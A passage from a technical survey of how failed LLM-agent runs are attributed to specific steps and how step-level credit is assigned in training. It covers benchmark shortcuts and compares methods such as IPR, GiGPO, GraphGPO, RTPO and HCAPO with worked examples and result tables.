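Inserted errors may not resemble the ones agents make on their own. The benchmark's software produces an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at the chosen step and letting the run continue. The resulting text can reveal which step was changed, so a model can score well without understanding the error.

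Xu and Gao tested this with a simple classifier on the two text systems in *Who&When Pro* that record the agent's reasoning. The classifier counts the words and word pairs in a single step, giving rarer ones more weight, and calculates how likely that step is to be the faulty one. Its input doesn't include the task or any other step. After training on some tasks, it picks the highest-scoring step in each run of other tasks.

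| Method | ALFAgent (household chores) | smolagents (code) |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, reasoning text only | 100% | 95.2% |
| Word classifier, everything except reasoning | 21.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | not tested |
| o3 | 56.3% | not tested |

In one ALFAgent run, the agent looks for a book in a drawer and finds the drawer empty. At the next step, it writes that "the book has been accounted for" and heads to the sofa to put the book down. A careful reader would notice the contradiction by comparing the two steps. The classifier cannot compare steps, but it still picks the faulty one by relying on words such as "already", "so" and "now", which are common in faulty steps.

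Xu and Gao cannot tell whether these words are traces of the inserted instruction or how an agent would normally describe this kind of mistake. An attentive person may also be able to recognise some of the errors from a single step. Either way, a perfect score on these runs does not show that a method can check one step against another.

The general-purpose models did not seem to use this shortcut. When another model reworded the reasoning at the faulty step, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 hardly changed. But the three general-purpose models did depend on having the reasoning text, and found only 11% to 15% of the errors when all of it was removed. They would probably do poorly on agents whose reasoning is hidden or does not reflect their actions.

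### Training a model on the labels

ALFAgent's runs contain a second shortcut. After an inserted error, the agent's remaining steps have no reasoning text, so the last step with reasoning is the faulty one in 310 of 311 runs.

Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small Qwen models, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the labels. Each found at least 99.7% of the errors in runs from other tasks, about 41 points more than GPT-4.1. But when Xu and Gao filled the empty reasoning fields with plausible sentences about the task, the smaller model's score fell by 98 to 99 points and the larger one's by 31 to 36. GPT-4.1's score fell by about 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by about 9. The errors were still at the same steps, so the fine-tuned models must have learned largely to detect where the reasoning stops.

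Training on artificial errors can still work. *AgenTracer* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained partly on labels made by inserting errors and partly on labels made by replaying failed runs with a changed step. On Who&When, which was not the source of those labels, it outperformed much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18%. This is better evidence than a high score on more runs from the pipeline that produced its training labels. But StepFinder, a classifier that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues trained on artificially corrupted runs, transferred less well, finding only 16% of the errors in the short Who&When runs and 13% in the long ones.

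### Natural and inserted errors compared

AFTraj, another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, has a test set of 108 runs with inserted errors and 55 in which the agent failed on its own. Methods receive a run one turn at a time and must flag the first faulty turn when it appears.

| Method | Inserted errors | Natural failures | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, current turn only | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
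| Classifier on a model's internal states | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 have the same overall score, but GPT-4.1 is far better on natural failures, the kind an agent produces during training. The classifier on internal states ranks first only because about two-thirds of the test set is inserted errors. If that share were below 63%, DeepSeek V4 Pro would overtake it.

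The type of task may explain some of the difference, because all the coding failures have inserted errors and most failures on agent tasks are natural. On agent tasks alone, the gap between inserted and natural errors shrank to 12.5 points for the word classifier and could be due to chance. In a larger set of 468 agent failures, Xu and Gao let classifiers compare scores across the whole run before choosing a turn. One classifier used only each turn's role, position and length, plus markers for thoughts and actions. It found 63% of the natural errors, slightly more than a classifier that used the words, so natural failures can also contain shortcuts.

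### How much position alone predicts

The simplest shortcut is to name the same position every time. For the 6,257 text runs in *Who&When Pro*, Xu and Gao always named either the last step or the one before it, whichever suited the agent system, and were right 51.4% of the time. This rule was right in 78.8% of runs for MathChat, a system that solves mathematics problems, but almost never for ALFAgent. On the benchmark's video tasks, naming the last step scored 63.3%, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4.1.

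A tendency to blame late steps lowers accuracy on the original Who&When, where the labelled error comes on average about a third of the way through a long run, but can help on Who&When Pro. This helps explain why the same models score so much higher on Who&When Pro. The 300 runs in the *DeFA* comparison cover a range of error positions, so position is probably not the whole explanation. The telltale text of inserted errors and the uncertain labels in Who&When may also explain some of the gap.

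Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found an even stronger effect of position. Always naming the last step matched 67% to 96% of their labels. They studied agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers, where success depends on the final state of a database. They took the decisive step to be the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result.

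Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11%, had a confirmed decisive step. In most of the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer over to a person while success was still possible. Every failure in the benchmark needs a label, so these are labelled at the point where the agent gave up, which is near the end. Always naming the last step did little better than chance on the failures with a confirmed decisive step, so the high scores came from the labelling convention rather than from how agents go wrong.

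Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting how much a method improves on the best simple position rule:

$$L=\mathrm{Acc}(f)-A_{\text{pos}}$$

If a method $f$ identifies the decisive error 75% of the time, and always naming the last step is right 70% of the time, the method's gain over that baseline, $L$, is only 5 points. The tested methods gained nothing over the baseline on failures where the agent gave up. Several published systems still clearly beat it on other data, so the position of the error does not explain all the progress.

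The choice of score can also change how a model compares with a trivial strategy. In the Aegis benchmark, a model must identify all the faulty agents in a conversation. Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure with partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only a completely correct set counted, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and blaming every agent scored 1.5%.

### Using model labels for training

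Even unreliable guesses about which step was the decisive error can focus the training penalty on it. In a failed run of 52 steps, a loss over the whole trajectory puts about 2% of the penalty on any one step. SOAP found the labelled error in 34% of the longer Who&When runs. If training penalised only the step SOAP picked, about a third of the total penalty across these runs would fall on the labelled errors.

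The remaining two-thirds would land on other steps. If these mistakes are random, they do little damage because they are spread thinly over many steps, but they add up if they follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 5 named the right step in 57% of the ALFAgent runs, a later one in 34% and an earlier one in 9%. If a model did equally well on the 18 failed invoice payments where the agent chose the wrong account, it would blame that choice about ten times and a later step about six times.

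Some of those later steps may also be errors, such as overlooking the name on the summary page. Others may be correct, such as entering the right amount, or sensible attempts to recover. When training compares whole trajectories, successful attempts largely cancel the penalty that correct steps receive in failed ones. If training only penalises the step that a model names in each failure, nothing cancels the penalty when the model names a correct step. An agent trained this way could learn not to retry after an error, because retries often look like the cause of a failure.

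A model can also be biased in judging whether the agent was at fault. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) studies failure attribution as a way to select training data. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's mistakes to defects in the task and produced plausible justifications for the agent's actions. Training on those judgments would leave out the failures the agent should learn from. The best setup, GPT-5.2 Codex with the ability to run code in a sandbox, nearly matched human agreement, with a kappa of 0.833 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This result doesn't contradict the much lower step accuracies, because deciding whether the agent or the task was at fault is easier than finding one step among many.

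Imperfect diagnoses can still be useful. The SDPO experiments, described earlier, relied on GPT-4o to pick the faulty turn, and the agent still improved. *DeFA* tested its diagnoses by using them to revise written instructions for agents that work with spreadsheets. In four settings, accuracy on 100 new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the usual way of analysing failures. The smallest gains could be due to chance, but accuracy was higher in all four settings. The experiment changed only the instructions, not the model's parameters, and an agent may be able to ignore bad advice more easily than it can unlearn a bad update.

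A model's choice of step is therefore more useful as a suggestion than as a finished training label. The five steps SOAP rated most suspicious included the labelled error in 91% of the short Who&When runs, though five steps is more than half of an average run there. In the long runs, which average 52 steps, they included it 51% of the time. Checking a step means correcting it and running the rest of the task again, so checking five takes much less work than checking all 52.

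## Comparing different actions from the same point

Models are unreliable at guessing which step was the decisive error, but a training method can test this directly. It returns the agent to a point in a trajectory, has it take a different action there, and compares the outcomes. In most published experiments, agents trained this way score several points higher than agents trained on whole attempts. However, a single comparison is too noisy to be reliable, repeating it at every step of a long task takes a lot of compute, and many environments cannot be returned to an earlier state.

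### ETO's step-level version

Song and colleagues tried step-level comparisons in 2024, alongside the whole-trajectory version of ETO. The agent follows the expert's trajectory up to some step, then chooses the next action itself and finishes the task. If its reward is lower than the expert's, its action at that step is paired with the expert's, with the expert's marked as preferred and the agent's as rejected. Both actions follow the same history, so the DPO loss changes only the probabilities of these two actions.

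| Training pairs | Learning rate | β | WebShop reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | – | – | 63.1 |
| Whole trajectories | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 67.4 |
| Single steps | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 8.3 |
| Single steps | 0.0000001 | 0.5 | 62.8 |
| Both kinds | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 64.3 |

With the settings that worked for whole trajectories, the step-level agent scored 8.3, less than half the model's score before any training. Song and colleagues suggest that the final reward may have been too inaccurate as a measure of an action's quality.

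The invoice example shows how often it can reject a correct action. Suppose the expert opens and reads the invoice, and the agent takes over at step 3 in 120 attempts. The agent fails in 48 of them, but in 30 of those failures it chose the right account. If it worded that choice differently from the expert, each of those 30 failures produces a pair that rejects a correct action. When the agent takes over at step 1 or 2, about 48 attempts also fail, and the rejected action is correct in every one.

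The comparison also favours the expert, because each result also depends on the later steps of whoever took the action. A good action by the agent can therefore lead to a worse result than the expert's because the agent's later steps were weaker.

Bad labels probably don't explain the whole collapse. Song and colleagues built the pairs the same way for both step-level runs, yet a lower learning rate and a stricter β were enough to keep the agent close to where it started. The DPO loss may also have contributed. Two actions at the same point often have nearly identical text, and DPO can then lower the probability of both. ETO has no imitation term to prevent this.

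### Averaging over five continuations

Later in 2024, Xiong and colleagues, a team that included Song, published a more successful method called Iterative step-level Process Refinement (IPR). After imitation training, each round works as follows:

1. The agent follows an expert trajectory for the first $t-1$ steps, chooses its own action at step $t$, and continues to the end. It does this for different values of $t$.
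2. A frozen copy of the imitation-trained agent completes the task five times after the agent's action and five times after the expert's. The average outcome reward is the action's score. If an action ends the task, its score is simply the reward it earned.
3. A program keeps the pair if the agent's action scores lower by more than a set threshold and the agent's own attempt earned less than the expert's.
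4. The agent trains on the sum of three losses: DPO on the step-level pairs, DPO on whole trajectories as in ETO, and imitation of the expert.

The improved agent then starts the next round. The same frozen copy of the imitation-trained agent continues after both actions, which removes the expert's unfair advantage. The score is therefore an estimate of how the task would go if that copy continued, even in later rounds when the agent in training has improved.

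Five continuations per account still leave a lot of noise. In the invoice example, the true difference between the two accounts is 0.6, and the formula given earlier gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.3/5}\approx0.24$ for the measured difference. The right account scores higher in 97% of comparisons, ties in 2%, and scores lower in about 0.5%, so five continuations are enough to detect an error as large as this one.

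They are far too few for small effects, since detecting a difference of five percentage points takes hundreds of runs with each action.

Noise also makes equally good actions look different, and the threshold is meant to filter out those differences. Xiong and colleagues set it to 0.5 for ALFWorld, 0.1 for the database task InterCodeSQL and 0.01 for WebShop. The table shows how these rules would affect the 120 attempts that start at step 3, assuming the expert chose the right account and all runs are independent.

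| Rule | Right accounts rejected | Wrong accounts rejected | Share of rejections that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuation, as in ETO's version | 30 | 18 | 38% |
| Five continuations, threshold 0.01 | 11 | 18 | 62% |
| Five continuations, threshold 0.5 | 1 | 12 | 91% |

The strict threshold misses a third of the errors that the other rules find, but almost everything it rejects is a real error. The reward in this example is pass-or-fail, like ALFWorld's. WebShop's rewards are graded, so small differences between actions can be real, which is a reason to use a lower threshold there.

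Xiong and colleagues also checked their WebShop labels against a separate rule that scores each page by the best purchase still possible from it. Up to 82% of the pairs were in the right order. That check required a difference of 0.35 within each pair, but training required only 0.01, so the training pairs were probably less accurate.

### Results of IPR

IPR scored higher than ETO in all three environments with Llama-2-7B. The figures are average rewards multiplied by 100.

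| Method | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 60.2 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 57.2 | 68.6 | 72.4 |
| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 74.7 |

IPR's lead on the 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks is three successes. Its WebShop lead is larger, but the table shows only each method's best round. IPR scored 63.6, 63.7, 68.2, 71.3 and 68.1 over five rounds of WebShop, so its first two rounds were worse than ETO and its best was about three points above the rounds before and after it. IPR also beat ETO with three other base models, by 3.3 to 5.8 points on WebShop and 2.3 to 4.6 on InterCodeSQL, which is better evidence than either lead.

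Removing one loss at a time shows what each contributed.

| Losses used | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 71.3 | 61.3 | 74.7 |
| Without whole-trajectory pairs | 70.2 | 59.3 | 72.4 |
| Without step-level pairs | 66.4 | 58.0 | 70.2 |
| Without imitation | 61.8 | 31.7 | 64.9 |

The step-level pairs mattered more than the whole-trajectory ones, and imitation mattered most. Without imitation, the InterCodeSQL agent scored far below the one trained by imitation alone. This suggests that ETO's step-level version lacked both good labels and a stabilising loss. Xiong and colleagues even used learning rates at least ten times as high as the one at which ETO's version collapsed.

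IPR's pairs also differ in that they compare everything from step $t$ onwards, not just the two actions at that step. If a payment went wrong at step 3, the loss does not penalize steps 1 and 2, but it still penalizes steps 4 to 6, including any that were correct. No experiment has varied the number of continuations, the imitation term and the content of the pairs one at a time, so how much each contributes to IPR's success is unknown.

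### The cost of continuations

A continuation from an early step has to complete almost the whole task. If a trajectory has $T$ steps and the agent completes the task $K$ times after each of them, the additional steps number about

$$K\,\big((T-1)+(T-2)+\cdots+1\big)=K\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

For five continuations this gives:

| Steps in the trajectory | Additional steps | Equivalent number of complete attempts |
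|---|---|---|
| 10 | 225 | about 23 |
| 100 | 24,750 | about 250 |
| 400 | 399,000 | about 1,000 |

Rating two actions at every step, as IPR does, doubles these numbers. On WebShop, where expert trajectories average about five steps, the added time is modest. Three rounds of IPR took 5.3 hours, compared with 2.5 hours for ETO and one hour for imitation. On a 100-step task, rating one trajectory would take roughly 25,000 additional steps. That is enough for 250 new attempts, from which the agent might learn more.

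One way to reduce the compute needed is to check only steps that already look suspicious. If five such steps are spread evenly over a 100-step trajectory, running five continuations from each takes about 1,250 steps in total. Another way is to reuse attempts that the agent has made anyway.

### Using states that recur

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* introduces GiGPO. Like GRPO, this method has the agent attempt each task eight times and scores each attempt against the group's average. It then looks for states that occur more than once, within an attempt or across attempts, and compares the actions taken there. It finds these states with a lookup table, so it needs no additional attempts and adds only about half a second to a six-minute training iteration.

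Each action's return is the reward that follows it, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ for every step until it arrives:

$$R_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}r_k$$

The step-level score is this return minus the average return of all actions taken in the same state, optionally divided by the standard deviation. GiGPO adds it to the ordinary GRPO score. An action whose state occurs only once gets a step-level score of zero, so GiGPO becomes GRPO if no states recur.

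In the invoice example, the comparison adds nothing at step 3, since all eight attempts reach the same list of accounts and the step-level group is the same as GRPO's. It helps later, on the summary page after a wrong choice of account. GRPO's average scores there are 0.5 too low because the wrong choice had already lowered the chance of success. GiGPO compares actions with the 0.1 success rate from that page, which gives the true advantages of +0.7 for noticing the mistake and −0.1 for overlooking it, apart from discounting. But at least two attempts have to reach the page, which happens in only about 40% of groups of eight.

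Early in training, many states recur because the agent moves in loops. After ten training iterations in ALFWorld, more than a fifth of distinct states occurred at least ten times. By iteration 140, most states occurred six to eight times, because the eight attempts now mostly followed the same route. More recurrence does not always provide more information, because if all eight attempts take the same action from a state, there are no different actions to compare.

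In the original experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B, GiGPO without division by the standard deviation solved 86.1% of ALFWorld tasks and 67.4% of WebShop tasks, 13.3 and 10.6 percentage points more than GRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 12.6 and 9.1 points.

### Distance to the goal

GiGPO still judges an action by how the attempt containing it ended. Suppose an agent on a page of search results opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. In another attempt, the agent clicks "next page" on the same page and never finds a suitable product. GiGPO would rate opening the wrong item above clicking "next page" because the first attempt succeeded.

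In *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) measured how common such mismatches are. Early in ALFWorld training, about 22% of the steps in failed attempts moved the agent closer to the goal, and about 65% of the steps in successful attempts did not.

Their method, GraphGPO, merges all attempts at a task into one graph. Each distinct state is a node, and each action is an arrow from one state to the next. The distance $d(s)$ is the smallest number of steps from state $s$ to the goal along any path in the graph, even one that combines parts of several attempts. An action that leads to state $s'$ earns

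$$R^G=r_{\text{succ}}\,\omega^{\,d(s')+1}$$

where $r_{\text{succ}}$ is the reward for success and $\omega$ is a factor between 0 and 1. If no path leads from $s'$ to the goal, its distance counts as one more than the largest finite distance in the graph. GraphGPO then compares each action with the others from the same state and adds the GRPO score.

The two attempts at shopping show the difference. The table uses a factor of 0.95 for both methods and leaves out the GRPO score.

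| Action on the results page | GiGPO | GraphGPO |
|---|---|---|
| Open the right item | +0.81 | +1.34 |
| Open the wrong item, then go back | +0.60 | −0.29 |
| Click "next page", then fail | −1.41 | −1.05 |

GraphGPO discourages opening the wrong item, whereas GiGPO reinforces it almost as strongly as opening the right one. Neither method shows whether "next page" was a mistake, because the right product might have been there even though no attempt found it.

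The shortest path can also make an action look better than it is. If one attempt chose the wrong account, noticed the mistake and paid the right supplier, the graph contains a path from the wrong account to success. The wrong choice then looks like a detour of a few steps, although this agent fails after it 90% of the time. GraphGPO scores an action as if the best continuation seen so far would follow, whereas the advantage depends on how the current agent would continue. In a random environment, a single lucky event can create such a path. Cheng and colleagues prove two guarantees for the method, but both assume a deterministic environment.

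The experiments compare all three methods on ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban, a box-pushing game that the agent sees as images. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B | Sokoban, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 | 67.1 |
| GiGPO | 90.9 | 94.3 | 73.8 | 78.4 | 76.9 |
| GraphGPO | 92.7 | 95.3 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 87.0 |

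GraphGPO's clearest gain over GiGPO is in Sokoban, where every move has a predictable effect and wasted moves are common. On ALFWorld, the two methods score within two points of each other. The standard deviations there are about one point and seem to cover only repeated testing, not repeated training.

In these results, GiGPO's lead over GRPO on ALFWorld stayed at 11 to 13 points, but its lead on WebShop shrank from about ten points in the original paper to about three because GRPO did much better this time. The teams behind the two papers overlap, so the change is unlikely to come from a different understanding of GiGPO.

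Sampling new attempts for tasks where all eight had the same outcome is simpler than using the graph, and it helped as much. When Cheng and colleagues did this with the smaller model, GiGPO rose to 96.4% on ALFWorld and 81.3% on WebShop, better than GraphGPO without resampling. GraphGPO with resampling did best, at 98.4% and 85.7%.

### Branching from the last turn backwards

Agents rarely reach the same state twice when they write long programs or search the open web. *RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore creates the states to compare from. The agent makes one complete attempt, and the software saves the state before each turn. Training starts with the last turn. The agent restarts several times from the state saved before that turn, and each new branch's score is its reward minus the average reward of the branches. The model is trained only on the text of that turn. The procedure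 then repeats from one turn earlier, with the updated agent completing the task.

Working backwards reduces the noise that later mistakes add to the score. By the time the agent trains on its choice of account, it has already practised reviewing the summary page, so fewer branches with the right account fail for a later reason. The continuations also always come from the current agent, unlike in IPR.

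The number of additional turns again grows quadratically with the length of the attempt. With seven branches per turn, a 100-turn attempt needs about 35,000 additional turns. Training also has to work backward one turn at a time, because the branches at turn 50, for example, depend on the updates at turns 51 to 100.

The method raised Qwen3-8B's average score on eight sets of mathematics and knowledge questions from 37.0 to 61.7. GRPO reached 53.7, and SeeUPO, another method that updates turn by turn, reached 57.7. The method therefore leads GRPO by 8 points and SeeUPO by 4. The headline improvements of 21.50% over GRPO and 10.76% over SeeUPO are differences between each method's relative gain over the untrained model.

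Better credit assignment may explain only a small part of these leads. In the main experiments, the agent read a shortened history. RTPO trained on exactly that text, while the baselines computed their updates from the full history. When Li and colleagues gave every method the full history on four mathematics benchmarks, RTPO averaged 79.1% on the first try, compared with 78.2% for ARPO, which also branches, and 76.3% for SeeUPO. The comparison did not include GRPO, so it doesn't show how much branching gains over scoring whole attempts.

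Another test compared fresh continuations with old ones from the start of training, with a formula correcting the old ones for changes in the agent since then. With fresh continuations, the agent correctly answered 30 of 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for research assistants, compared with 24 using old ones. On 100 questions from XBench, it answered 15 correctly, compared with 8. On 2,096 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the old continuations did slightly better, with 261 correct answers against 254. Fresh continuations may matter more for longer searches, as Li and colleagues suggest, but the question sets where they helped are small.

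### Step-level information from expert trajectories

Chen and Yuille's Agentic-DPO avoids continuations by comparing the agent's proposed actions with those in an expert trajectory. At each step of the trajectory, the agent proposes four actions without carrying them out. A program discards any that match the expert's action, for instance by calling the same tool with the same arguments. The expert's action then becomes the preferred side of a pair, and the most probable of the remaining proposals becomes the rejected side.

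At step 3 of the invoice payment, at least one of the four proposals uses the wrong account 52% of the time, and the resulting pair rejects that choice. Steps 1 and 2 produce no pairs because the agent always does what the expert did. There are no later steps to add noise.

But nothing checks that the rejected action was a mistake. If the agent proposes to look up the supplier's tax number before choosing an account, and the expert didn't, the lookup counts as wrong even if it would have made the payment safer. The method relies on the expert being right and on tasks having few good alternatives to the expert's actions.

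With this method, the 9-billion-parameter agent solved 41.4% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, about as many as with GRPO and nearly twice as many as with imitation. The method also augments the data by renaming tools and rewriting actions in other formats. Imitation with the same augmentation reached only 23.8%, so most of the gain came from the comparison with the agent's own mistakes. Each training step took 1.6 times as long as with imitation, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO. Sampling more than four proposals brought little further improvement.

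Agentic-DPO can only correct mistakes at points the expert reached. An agent that has already chosen the wrong account gets no practice in recovering from that mistake, because the expert was never in that situation. Chen and Yuille expect online training to do better on tasks that take the agent far from the expert's path.

Failed expert trajectories can fill some of this gap. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 solved only about 35% of the WebShop training tasks, and the usual methods discard the failed trajectories. But GPT-4 often did something useful before failing. For example, when none of the products fit, it clicked "next page", while the smaller agent bought one of them.

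The method restarts the agent from five evenly spaced points along each expert trajectory to find the useful parts. If the agent fails from the beginning but succeeds from the first restart point, the expert's actions before that point probably helped. The agent then learns to imitate those actions followed by its own successful completion. If it succeeds from one point but fails from the next, the expert probably made a mistake in between. If a later restart succeeds, the agent learns the expert's recovery from that mistake, but not the mistake itself.

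Restarting from five points takes only about 260 steps on a 100-step trajectory. But a single restart from each point is as noisy as ETO's single continuation. If the agent's chance of success is 60% from two neighbouring points, it fails from the first and succeeds from the second 24% of the time, even though the expert's actions between them made success no more likely. Such an error does less harm here than in ETO because the agent only imitates trajectories that ended in success, so bad luck never leads to a penalty for a correct step.

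The table shows the share of tasks solved with Llama-3-8B. RFT, which trains the agent to imitate its own successes, used six attempts per task in each round here, the same number of runs as the new method.

| Method | WebShop, 11,338 expert trajectories | WebShop, 2,835 | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 42.0% | 37.8% | 57.5% |
| RFT, six attempts | 53.6% | 41.4% | 62.5% |
| Restarts along GPT-4's trajectories | 58.4% | 46.8% | 68.5% |
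| Restarts along GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's | 62.0% | 50.0% | – |

Trajectories from the weaker GPT-3.5 also helped, although that model solved only 23% of tasks itself. In a separate test with one round of training, the model reached a 40% success rate on the smaller WebShop set with two runs per task, one of them from a restart point. It did not reach that rate with eleven runs per task that all started from the beginning. Lan and colleagues picked the best model from all rounds, which makes the results look somewhat better than they are.

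### Restoring the same point exactly

IPR, RTPO and the restarts along expert trajectories all depend on replay. Replay is easy in WebShop because each click always leads to the same page, so a program can return the agent to an earlier point by repeating the recorded clicks. Lan and colleagues assume that they can set the environment to any state. GiGPO and GraphGPO only have to start each task from the same state and detect when two later states match, and Agentic-DPO never runs the environment.

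An agent working in an office or on a server changes more things. Replaying the invoice payment means restoring the payment system's database, any files the agent changed, the page on the screen, the login session and the exact text the model had read. Saving a complete copy of a virtual machine covers most of this. It doesn't cover anything outside the machine, such as an email a supplier has already received or a bank transfer that has already gone through, so this kind of training needs a test system that simulates these outside services.

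Even a restored copy can behave differently from the original if the environment uses random numbers. Setting the same random seed does not prevent this, because a computer's random numbers usually come from a fixed sequence and the seed only determines where that sequence starts. If the live run has used forty numbers by step 3, its next one is the forty-first, but a copy that starts again from the seed gets the first. A simulated server that was working in the live run might then fail in the copy. An exact replay therefore also has to restore the position in the sequence.

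This matters little for average scores. If a program restores the same snapshot for two actions and lets each continue many times, both actions have the same chance of good or bad luck. It matters much more when one side of the comparison is the recorded attempt. Suppose the agent did everything right, but the payment system, which randomly rejects one payment in ten, rejected this one. If the agent made any harmless change at step 3 and then repeated the same correct steps, a new random draw would let the payment succeed nine times out of ten, and the choice of account would look like the decisive error. Restarting from step 3 without changing anything would show that it wasn't, because that payment would usually succeed too.

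## Estimating the credit of a step without branching

When a developer cannot return an environment to an earlier state, a training method has to estimate each step's credit from attempts the agent has already made. Researchers have based these estimates on four sources: the known outcome, estimated values, the agent's own account of which steps mattered, and the probabilities a trained model assigns to its actions. Most of these methods beat training on outcomes alone in their own papers, but few experiments check whether the credit goes to the right steps.

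### Actions that look likely in hindsight

A helpful action is more common in successful attempts than in attempts overall. Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, expresses this as a ratio:

$$\rho(s,a)=\frac{h(a\mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The denominator is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and the numerator is the same probability among attempts that go on to succeed. In the 120 invoice attempts, the ratios for the two accounts are:

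| Choice at step 3 | Share of all attempts | Share of successes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right account | 100 of 120 (83.3%) | 70 of 72 (97.2%) | 1.17 |
| Wrong account | 20 of 120 (16.7%) | 2 of 72 (2.8%) | 0.17 |

By Bayes' rule, the ratio also equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it:

$$\rho(s,a)=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}=1+\frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

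This gives the same numbers, $0.7/0.6\approx1.17$ and $0.1/0.6\approx0.17$. With a pass-or-fail reward, the ratio is therefore the advantage on a different scale. Counting works in this example because there are only two choices, but an agent that writes free text rarely repeats an action word for word.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the model itself to estimate the ratio. In their method, HCAPO, a program adds the successful result to the prompt and calculates how probable each recorded action now looks to the model. The model generates no new text, so this takes only about 8% of the training time. The score of action $a_t$, with tokens $y_1,y_2,\ldots$, is

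$$g_t=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{5\,|a_t|}\sum_j\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid y_{<j},s_t,\text{result})\Big)$$

Dividing by the number of tokens $|a_t|$ keeps long actions from scoring lower, and the factor of 5 brings all scores closer together. Tan and colleagues consider the denominator of the ratio too hard to calculate for free text, so they divide by the average score of all actions in the attempt, $\bar g$, and keep the result between 0.8 and 1.2. The action's credit is then

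$$Q_t=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{g_t}{\bar g},\,0.8,\,1.2\Big)\;0.95^{\,T-t}\,R$$

HCAPO standardises these credits across the group and adds them to the GRPO score.

The average is a poor substitute for the true denominator. Opening the invoice is highly predictable whether or not the model knows the result, so its true ratio is 1, but it scores above the attempt's average and gets extra credit. The formula also can't distinguish between the steps of a failed attempt, because the reward is 0 and $Q_t$ is therefore 0 at every step. Choosing the wrong account gets the same credit as opening the invoice.

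With Qwen2.5-7B, HCAPO solved 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from recurring states, solved almost as many, at 90.8% and 72.8%. The model tended to undervalue preparatory steps such as walking to a cupboard, and averaging each step's credit with the next step's raised HCAPO's ALFWorld result to 96.9%. On seven sets of search questions, Tan and colleagues report an average of 48.3 for HCAPO and 47.2 for GiGPO, but HCAPO's seven scores average 47.3.

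HCAPO also shortened WebShop attempts from about 7.8 steps to 5.8, which Tan and colleagues attribute to the hindsight score suppressing redundant actions. The discount could explain some of this, because it gives more credit to short successes even if every ratio is 1. It gives the first step of a 20-step success 38% as much credit as the last step, while the ratio can change a step's credit by at most 20%. A control with all ratios set to 1 would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include one.

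### Hindsight from success rates

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid asking the model by estimating the success probabilities in Bayes' rule directly. Like GraphGPO, their method merges all attempts at a task into a graph of states. It then solves for the success probability $\hat\Phi$ of every state:

$$\hat\Phi(s)=0.95\sum_a\hat q(a\mid s)\,\hat\Phi(s'_a)$$

$\hat q(a\mid s)$ is the share of visits to $s$ in which the agent took action $a$, and $s'_a$ is the state that followed. $\hat\Phi$ is 1 at a success and 0 at a failure. The factor of 0.95 penalizes actions that lead to long detours and guarantees a single solution even if the graph contains loops. An action's credit is the logarithm of the hindsight ratio, $\log\hat\Phi(s'_a)-\log\hat\Phi(s)$, with values of $\hat\Phi$ below 0.01 raised to 0.01. Ignoring the discount, the right account gets a credit of $\log1.17=+0.15$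 and the wrong one gets $\log0.17=-1.79$.

GraphHCA counts how often each continuation occurred, so the estimated chance of success after the wrong account stays near one in ten. GraphGPO uses only the shortest recorded path to success. To test this difference, Zhu and colleagues replaced GraphHCA's average over continuations with the best continuation and changed nothing else. The success rate on ALFWorld fell from 95.7% to 90.1%, close to GraphGPO's 91.0%.

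The last part of the calculation loses some of this information, because GraphHCA standardises the credits of all actions taken from the same state before adding them to the GRPO score. If seven of eight attempts choose the right account and one chooses the wrong one, the standardised credits are +0.38 and −2.65, whether the estimated success rates differ by 60 percentage points or by one.

The method also assumes that the same action always leads to the same next state, and that the chance of success depends only on that state. As explained earlier, random payment rejections break the first assumption, and an agent's memory of earlier pages can break the second.

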